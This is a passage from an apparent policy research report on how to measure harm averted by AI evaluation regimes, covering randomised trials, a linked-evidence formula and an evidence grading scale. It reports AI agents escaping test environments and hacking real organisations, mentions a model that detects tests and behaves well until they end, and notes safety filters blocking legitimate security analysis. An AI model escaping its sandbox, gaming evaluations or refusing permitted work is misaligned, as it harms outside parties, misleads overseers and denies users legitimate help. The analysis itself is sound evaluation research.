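| Date | Deeper testing this year or next year | It shows only short-term effects |
| Feature | Which of a company's new features get deeper testing | Features share code and staff |
| Evaluator | A tester the lottery picks, or one the deployer picks | It needs a pool of qualified testers |
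| Announced chance | A 10% or a 50% chance of deeper testing | Deployers have to believe the figures |

The last option would measure the anticipation effect, because any difference in incidents before the first test must come from the announcement. The US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* examines, among other things, whether employers who expect an inspection behave differently.

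Randomly assigning products to evaluators can also show whether failing a product prevents harm, even if every product gets the same kind of test. Suppose strict evaluators fail 40% of their products and lenient ones fail 20%. Suppose also that all the products assigned to strict evaluators go on to cause an average of 0.24 incidents each a year, and those assigned to lenient evaluators 0.26. For every 100 products, the 20 additional failures then prevent two incidents a year, or 0.1 per additional failure. This estimate applies only to borderline products, on which evaluators disagree. It also assumes that strict evaluators don't reduce incidents in some other way, such as by giving better advice.

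One trial can randomise both the depth of testing and the choice of evaluator. Each deployer then contributes to both comparisons, so the trial needs few extra participants unless the researchers also want to know whether independent evaluators make deeper testing more effective.

### A trial with deployers

Suppose that every deployer in a trial runs agents with access to customers' accounts and completes whatever evaluation the law requires. A lottery gives half of them deeper testing in the first year and the other half in the second. Researchers count serious incidents in the first year, starting from the date of the lottery, and compare the deployers by assigned group. A serious incident might be an unauthorised payment above a fixed sum or a leak of private data.

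If deployers average 0.30 incidents a year with ordinary evaluation and 0.20 with deeper testing, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 + 0.20) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 392

The event-count formula for rare harms gives almost the same answer. But incidents at different deployers may not be independent, because many deployers might hire the same integrator, a firm that sets up AI agents for its clients. If the lottery assigns all 11 clients of each integrator to the same group, a correlation of 0.05 between their results multiplies the variance by 1 + 10 × 0.05, or 1.5, and the trial then needs about 600 deployers per group.

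| Assumption | Deployers per group if independent | With variance inflated by half |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents fall from 0.30 to 0.20 | 400 | 600 |
| The same, but 80% of the tested group and 24% of the controls actually get deeper testing | 1,240 | 1,860 |
| Incidents fall from 0.30 to 0.27 | 5,000 | 7,400 |

The second row uses the inspection rates from the federal workplace trial. Dilution on that scale would more than triple the required size of the AI trial, so paying for testing to be done promptly may be cheaper than recruiting more deployers.

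The third row is for a 10% fall, about what the California inspections achieved. The workplace studies could look for such small effects partly because they had many more injuries to count. In the federal trial, 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection was a 4% fall, which implies about 20 serious injuries per workplace over four years. An AI trial could raise its count by including milder incidents, but it would then measure serious harm less directly. With only 1,200 deployers, a null result would rule out a large benefit, but there could still be a smaller one that was useful.

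A pilot should come first. Wilder and Zhou recommend pilots for finding practical obstacles, and warn against using them to judge whether an intervention works. With 25 deployers in each group, researchers would expect about 7.5 incidents in one group and 5 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. But they would learn how many deployers accept the test and how long repairs take. Wilder and Zhou also want researchers to publicly register the outcome and method of analysis before collecting data, which machine-learning conferences don't require.

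### Repairs and habits that cross between groups

A repair to the underlying model reaches both groups, as it does in a comparison between states. If such repairs lower the control group's rate from 0.30 to 0.25, and the tested group's rate is 0.20, the trial will show only half the real benefit. Hiding a flaw from the developer to protect the experiment would be indefensible. Researchers can instead log these repairs and report the trial's result as the effect of deployers' own changes.

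Contamination through integrators is easier to prevent, because the lottery can assign an integrator's clients as a block. Researchers can also measure it. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* is a study of what happens at the sister sites and neighbours of workplaces that OSHA inspected at random. An AI trial could similarly follow untested products owned by the same parent company as a tested one.

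Evaluators who work in both groups can carry habits from one to the other. Near the end of the Gujarat audit trial, the researchers checked some readings at control factories for the first time. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked then reported more accurately at other control factories, apparently because they realised that those readings might be checked too. Using separate evaluators for each group would avoid this. But comparing the same auditors' work in both groups also gave the best evidence that incentives had changed their behaviour, so some overlap may be useful in a trial of evaluator incentives.

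### Counting incidents equally in both groups

Deeper testing, like a new duty to report incidents, can raise the share of incidents that deployers record. Suppose testing lowers the true incident rate from 0.30 to 0.20. If control deployers detect 60% of their incidents and tested deployers detect 90%, both groups will report a rate of 0.18, and the data will not show the reduction.

Workplace researchers have met this problem. OSHA requires firms to keep injury logs, and inspectors often make them keep better ones. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. The California study used workers' compensation claims because an inspection doesn't change firms' reasons for recording them. The federal study relied partly on OSHA's data, so if employers supplied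 the injury figures, better recording may have hidden some of the inspections' benefit.

An AI trial could use insurance claims, bank records of disputed payments and complaints to a regulator to count incidents. For incidents that leave no outside record, the same reviewers should examine a random sample of logs from every deployer, without knowing which group the deployer is in. Every deployer would have to keep logs in the same form, starting before the lottery, because reviewers can't find incidents that a deployer in the control group never recorded.

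### When to stop the trial

An independent board should see the results as they arrive and have the power to end the trial. But repeatedly checking for a significant difference raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, that chance is about 8% with two checks and about 14% with five.

A common solution is to require much stronger evidence for stopping before the planned end, such as a p-value below 0.001. Halfway through a trial with 400 independent deployers per group, the expected count of 60 incidents against 40 wouldn't be enough to stop, but 67 against 33 would. The board can require less evidence to stop if deeper testing seems to cause harm, for instance because deployers respond by removing a safeguard that produces too many complaints.

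Some findings require action before the results reach a statistical threshold. If a tester discovers that an agent is leaking medical records, the deployer has to fix the leak that day, and so does any deployer in the control group whose agent is known to have the same fault. The registered plan should state which findings trigger a warning to everyone.

### The objection that withholding evaluation is unethical

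Users of an unevaluated product might suffer harm that a test would have prevented, and they haven't consented to being in an experiment. This is a good reason not to cancel required evaluations to create a control group. In the trial above, both groups complete every required test, and the lottery decides only which companies receive additional testing, or the order in which they receive it.

The case for a lottery is strongest when there aren't enough evaluators. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) describes a federal programme that could not inspect every workplace on its list and assigned inspections at random. If qualified testers can carry out 600 deep evaluations a year and 1,200 deployers are waiting, half of them will have to wait whether or not anyone studies the result. If there are enough testers for everyone, the researchers are causing the delay, so they need real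 doubt about whether deeper testing helps, and the board should keep the delay short.

Choosing at random still has a drawback when regulators know which deployers are dangerous, as the Gujarat simulations suggest. A reasonable compromise is to test the riskiest deployers immediately, outside the trial, and randomise the rest. The result would then apply only to deployers of moderate risk.

Randomising can make up for part of that loss later by improving targeting. Using data from OSHA's random inspections, Johnson and colleagues estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Those workplaces would have been much harder to identify without data from random inspections.

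### Why the result would not carry over to catastrophes

A trial with 1,200 deployers would almost certainly record no catastrophes, so it would measure the effect of evaluations on incidents such as wrongful payments and data leaks. Evaluators may be good at finding the causes of these incidents, because the same badly configured tool fails repeatedly. A catastrophe might instead depend on a skilled attacker, or on a model that detects the test and behaves well until it is over.

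Deployers and frontier developers also respond differently to what an evaluation finds. A deployer can limit an agent's refunds in an afternoon at little cost, whereas a developer that finds a catastrophic risk may have to cancel its most valuable product. Deployers have no control over whether someone steals the model's weights. If a trial with deployers showed that randomly assigned evaluators report more honestly than ones the company picked, it would be reasonable to try random assignment with frontier developers. But a one-third fall in wrongful refunds would be a much poorer guide to how far evaluation reduces the risk of a pandemic. Effects can differ even between policies aimed at the same problem. In India, changing the auditors' incentives reduced industrial pollution, while doubling the inspections barely improved compliance.

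## Combining the evidence into an estimate of harm averted

Nobody appears to have compared injuries with and without an AI evaluation regime, so an estimate of harm averted has to combine separate evidence on each step by which an evaluation might prevent harm. Medical researchers call this linked evidence and have worked out when to trust it.

### When medicine accepts linked evidence

Since 2005, Australian guidelines have let reviewers use linked evidence when they advise the government on which medical tests to fund. The reviewers collect studies of a test's accuracy, studies of whether its results change doctors' decisions, and trials of the treatment that follows, then combine them to judge how the test affects patients' health. A trial of the testing and treatment together would be better, but *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests*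 points out that such a trial needs many patients and long follow-up, and that the technology has often changed by the time it ends. Such changes are a bigger problem for trials of AI evaluations, because developers replace their models within months.

*The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests* (Merlin, Lehman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed Australian assessments of tests for 89 medical uses. Linked evidence featured in 96% of them, and the assessors reported difficulties with it in 22. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) found seven agencies elsewhere with detailed guidance on tests. All seven prefer direct evidence from a single study, and four recommend linking evidence from separate studies when there is no direct evidence.

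The main condition, transferability, is that the people in the treatment trials resemble those whom the new test will send for treatment. The old trials still apply if a new scan finds the same tumours as the old one with less discomfort. If it finds extra cases, reviewers need evidence that treatment helps those patients too, and Merlin and colleagues consider linked evidence uninformative without it. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, give the example of a newer lung scan that picks up milder blood clots than the older method, so treatment might do the extra patients more harm than good.

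*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) reduces the question to two assumptions. The extra patients must be at high enough risk to need treatment, and the treatment must work about as well for them as for the patients in the trials. The paper discusses magnetic resonance imaging for breast cancer, which finds tumours that other scans miss and leads to more extensive surgery. It was unclear whether the extra surgery made women healthier, and false positives led to extra biopsies and sometimes to unnecessary mastectomies.

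By the same reasoning, linked evidence would be fairly convincing for an AI test that finds familiar jailbreaks more cheaply, if someone had already shown that the usual fix reduces harm. It would be weak for a test that flags a new danger, such as a model that deceives its developer, because nobody has measured whether any response to that danger works.

The most common difficulty in Merlin and colleagues' review, in nine of the 22 problem cases, was an imperfect reference standard, so reviewers had no reliable way to tell who was ill. AI evaluators are in a worse position because they have no independent list of dangerous models. They can count the dangerous models they flagged, but they can't tell how many they missed.

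### The formula and a worked example

The steps of the chain can be written as one calculation:

harm averted = H × s × r × e × (1 − d) − C

| Term | Meaning | Invented value | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Harm expected without the regime | 100 injuries a year | Using the harm seen after the regime began |
| s | Share of that harm that comes from flaws the tests flag | 0.6 | Counting flaws instead of harm |
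| r | Chance that a flag brings a response | 0.5 | Crediting repairs that the developer would have made anyway |
| e | Share of the flagged harm that the response removes | 0.7 | Rerunning only the test that failed |
| d | Share of the removed harm that reappears through other products | 0.3 | Following only the tested product |
| C | Harm that the regime causes | 2 injuries a year | Leaving it out |

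Of the 100 injuries, 60 come from flaws that the tests flag. Developers respond to half of the flags, which covers 30 injuries, and their responses would prevent 21 of them. Displacement reduces this to 14.7, and subtracting the two injuries the regime causes leaves 12.7. Registers of findings can supply r, and controlled trials of the responses can supply e and d.

It is easy to mistake the share of flaws found for s. If the tests catch nine flaws that cause one injury each and miss one that causes 91, they have found 90% of the flaws, but those flaws cause only 9 of the 100 injuries, so s is 0.09.

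| Change | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7 |
| Better tests: s rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 20.1 |
| Perfect tests: s rises to 1 | 22.5 |
| Firmer responses: r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 24.5 |

With these values, even perfect tests would do less good than getting developers to act on 90% of the flags. If developers acted on fewer than about 7% of them, the regime would do more harm than good. Different values could change the priorities, but because the terms multiply, the smallest term usually has the most room for proportional improvement.

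### How uncertainty multiplies

The figure of 12.7 looks more precise than it is. Suppose the evidence is consistent with s between 0.4 and 0.8, r between 0.3 and 0.7, e between 0.5 and 0.9, and d between 0.1 and 0.5. The chain gives 3 injuries averted with all four at their least favourable values and 45 with all four at their most favourable. Varying any one of them alone changes the result by at most a factor of 2.3, but varying all four together changes it by a factor of 15. If C could be anything from 1 to 5, the net result ranges from −2 to 44, so the analyst can't be sure that the regime helps.

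It is unlikely that all four terms sit at the same extreme if the errors in them are independent. Treating each range as a 90% interval and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives

spread factor = exp √[Σ (½ ln(high ÷ low))²] ≈ 2.0

The middle estimate is about 12 injuries before subtracting C, and the combined range is roughly 6 to 23. If H could be anywhere between 50 and 200, the range widens to between 4 and 31.

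The same calculation helps researchers decide what to study next. Of the four terms in the chain, r contributes the most variance (38%), so a better register of findings would narrow the estimate more than another benchmark would. When H is also uncertain, it contributes half of the total variance, and the money would be better spent on finding out how much harm there is. Hyde and Peters, in *Composite evaluations of tests*, recommend building a preliminary model for this purpose before designing the studies that will feed into it.

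Errors are less likely to be independent when one company supplies most of the inputs. A developer that is too optimistic about its tests is probably also too optimistic about its repairs, in which case the range of 3 to 45 is more realistic than 6 to 23.

### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the flaws that tests catch are also the flaws that developers are especially likely, or unlikely, to repair. Suppose two kinds of flaw cause 50 injuries each and the other values are unchanged.

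| | First kind | Second kind | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps unrelated | s = 0.6, r = 0.5 | s = 0.6, r = 0.5 | 12.7 |
| Easily found flaws are easily repaired | s = 0.9, r = 0.8 | s = 0.3, r = 0.2 | 17.1 |
| Easily found flaws are costly to repair | s = 0.9, r = 0.2 | s = 0.3, r = 0.8 | 8.3 |

The average s is 0.6 and the average r is 0.5 in every row, yet the answer in the last row is half the answer in the row above it. The last row is plausible because developers probably test their flagship models hardest, and those are the models they are least willing to delay.

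Other pairs of terms can also be related. Withdrawing a product removes all the harm it would have done, so e is high, but it also sends every user elsewhere, so d is high. A developer that trains its model on the evaluators' prompts may report a repair after every flag even though e stays close to zero. Calculating the result separately for each kind of harm and each kind of response, then adding up the results, solves this problem.

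### Adding the anticipation effect

The product covers only harm averted after a test result. If developers build safer products because they expect a test, that benefit needs its own term, A, and the chain then works on whatever harm is left:

harm averted = A + (H − A) × s × r × e × (1 − d) − C

Suppose anticipation prevents 20 of the 100 injuries. The chain then averts 11.8 of the remaining 80, for a total of about 30. Adding 20 to the original 12.7 would count some injuries twice and give 33.

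Even 30 may be too high, because developers who expect a test will first fix the flaws it would have found. If s falls to 0.4 as a result, the total is about 26. A can also be negative, for instance if developers delay safety updates to avoid triggering a new test.

Medical tests can also help people without changing any decision. Staub and colleagues describe a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident but did not change their treatment plans. In some reports, patients who had scans still did slightly better, apparently because the scans reassured them.

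### Harm that the regime causes

In its current guidelines, Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC, 2024) asks reviewers to report adverse events that a test itself causes separately from safety problems further downstream. AI evaluations can cause both kinds of harm.

**Accidents during testing.** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine, and reached credentials and some internal data. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the effects on itself, Hugging Face and others (OpenAI, 2026).

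Other developers then found similar accidents of their own. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that in one case, harmful software ran on 15 outside systems before it was removed. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

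These reports describe damage to computers and data rather than to people's health, so an analyst who measures H in injuries would need to calculate this damage separately. All of the accidents belong in C if the analyst is comparing testing with no testing. If the analyst is estimating what a new law adds to voluntary testing, C should exclude accidents in tests that developers would have run anyway, because those would happen with or without the law. OpenAI also tightened its controls after the break-in, and an analyst who attributes that improvement to the regime must attribute the break-in to it as well.

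**False alarms.** A test can lead a developer to restrict something harmless, or to add a safeguard that blocks legitimate work. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The team complained that the models' safety filters got in the way, according to The Record. One case doesn't show how often this happens. An estimate would require the number of legitimate requests that the filters block and the harm caused by blocking each one.

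**Delayed benefits.** Delaying a release, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, postpones any benefits of the new model and keeps users on the previous one, which may be less safe. Displacement reduces this loss, because some users will get the same help from a rival product in the meantime.

The C of 2 in the worked example could break down as follows, again with invented figures.

| Source of harm | Calculation | Injuries a year |
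|---|---|---|
| Accidents during testing | 4 break-ins × 0.05 injuries each | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 16,000 blocked legitimate requests × 1 injury per 20,000 | 0.8 |
| Delayed benefits | 12 injuries prevented a year × a delay of one month | 1.0 |

The first row leaves out the possibility of a much worse accident. Suppose each of the four break-ins also had a one-in-1,000 chance of growing into an event that injures 5,000 people. That would add 20 expected injuries a year, more than the 14.7 that the chain averts. Nobody has a good estimate of this probability, and it may be far lower. But an analyst who includes rare catastrophes in H also has to include in C the ones that testing could cause. For the most capable agents, the security of the test environment could determine whether the regime helps at all.

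An estimate can also subtract the same harm twice. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues noticed this risk in European guidance that assesses a test's safety separately from its effectiveness. If a trial measured e by counting injuries among all users, including those the safeguard wrongly refused, then e already reflects the harm from false alarms, and including it in C would count it again.

### A safety case that turns test results into expected harm

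*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a related calculation for a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. This one covers novices who might use the assistant to cause large-scale harm.

First, experts write a set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get answers to them despite the safeguards. This produces a curve that relates the hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests answered. A model then converts the extra hours into risk:

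expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long a person keeps trying. Safeguards leave the information in the assistant intact but make each useful answer slower to get, so more people give up before they succeed.

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and each success would injure 100 people. Half of the novices give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 25. With the safeguards on, a novice must spend a week and a half evading them for each week of useful requests. Someone who persists for 25 weeks therefore gets as much help as they would in 10 weeks without safeguards.

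| | Success within 10 weeks | Success within 25 weeks | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 25 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 20% | 150 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 60 |

The assistant with safeguards adds 35 injuries a year to the existing risk, and the developer compares this number with its limit. The safeguards avert 90. (The paper's printed equation for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake. Anyone who followed it here would find that the assistant makes the world safer by 90 injuries a year.)

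The safety case is more explicit than most claims about evaluation, because it puts harm on the same scale as the test result and lists its assumptions, "some of which are false" according to Clymer and colleagues. For example, it assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed and that novices will struggle with the safeguards instead of switching to another product. This sets d to zero in the formula for harm averted.

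The argument also comes close to setting r to 1. It requires the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise, and offers only the developer's own policy as evidence that this will happen. Zhu found that most material changes to existing safety commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which is a reason to want more evidence than a policy. To check whether a month would be soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard, and find that the estimated risk takes three months to pass the limit. This result depends on example values and assumes that attempts to cause harm take weeks or months. They accept that a month would be too slow for harm that someone could cause in a few days.

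Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, and suggest choosing cautious values. They call the drawback of caution "crying wolf". If the developer's limit were 40 injuries a year, the assistant in the example would pass with an estimate of 35. Doubling the assumed number of attempts as a precaution would raise the estimate to 70 and block the assistant's release.

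Cautious values, which deliberately overstate danger, are suitable for deciding whether a product is safe enough, but they exaggerate how much harm the safeguards avert. Doubling the assumed number of attempts, for example, raises the estimated harm averted from 90 to 180. Measuring harm averted requires central estimates, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty.

### What simulations of the evaluation ecosystem can add

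The formula treats s, r, e and d as fixed, but each can change as companies, customers and regulators react to test results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates such reactions over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation includes six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, the media and 51 groups of customers. Either language models or simple rules determine the organisations' actions, depending on the run.

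They used it to study what happens when an evaluator keeps a benchmark's questions and scoring weights secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction with the product on most benchmarks, but widened the gap on a few because the secret weights rewarded abilities that customers cared about less.

The simulation's outcome is customer satisfaction, and the researchers fixed the severity of incidents in advance and built in the assumption that spending on safety makes incidents less likely, so the results are not evidence about real harm. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor", which is fair. Researchers can use it to identify which terms might drift, and in which direction, so that they know what to measure again.

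If developers learn to pass the tests and s drifts down by 10% a year, it falls from 0.6 to 0.35 after five years, and the harm averted in the worked example falls from 12.7 to 6.7. An estimate based on the regime's first year would then be almost twice as high as it should be.

### A scale for judging claims

*Guidelines for guideline developers* cites a 2002 review that found more than 60 systems for grading evidence in medicine, of widely varying quality. Staub and colleagues start from a six-level hierarchy for medical tests that ranks accuracy below changes in treatment, and changes in treatment below patients' health. The scale here applies the same idea to the claim that an AI evaluation regime reduced harm.

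| Grade | Evidence | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A count of tests or published policies | The regime exists | A statement that a developer evaluates every release |
| 1 | Tests found dangers that were really there | The tests detect something | Simulations that predicted misbehaviour in GPT-5 models |
| 2 | Tracing shows that a result changed a decision | Someone acted on the tests | Repairs to ChatGPT Agent after government testing |
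| 3 | The response improved a proxy for harm, relative to a comparison group | The response made the product better in that respect | Smaller error gaps at the companies named in Gender Shades, though without a full baseline |
| 4 | A linked estimate covers every term, including d and C, and its whole range is above zero | The regime probably reduced harm, if the links hold | None known for AI |
| 5 | A natural experiment or well-matched comparison found less harm under the regime | The regime probably reduced harm in that setting | None known for AI |
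| 6 | A randomised trial found less harm under the regime | The regime reduced harm in that setting | California's workplace inspections |

Grades 1 to 4 build on one another, so a claim can't reach grade 3 without evidence that a test result led to the response. Grades 5 and 6 can stand alone, because a comparison of injuries measures the effect of the whole chain, even if nobody knows which step reduced injuries. A claim should lose a grade if the people making it chose the outcome or the period after seeing the data, or left out products that dropped out of the regime.

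The grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, and it applies only to the harm that somebody measured.

Linked evidence and a direct comparison will sometimes disagree, and Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues found no guidance on what to do when that happens. It seems sensible to trust a sound trial's result for the setting it covered, and to treat the disagreement as a sign that one of the links is wrong. For instance, anyone who had linked earlier diagnosis to better survival would have predicted a larger fall in deaths than the ovarian screening trial found.

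In a typical claim, OpenAI announced a 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies about self-harm after an update. The claim falls short of grade 3 because there was no control group. Crediting an evaluation regime with any of the fall would also require showing that a test result prompted the update. A dated internal record of that result and the plans it changed would bring the claim to grade 2. Releasing the update to a random half of users first could have brought it to grade 3.
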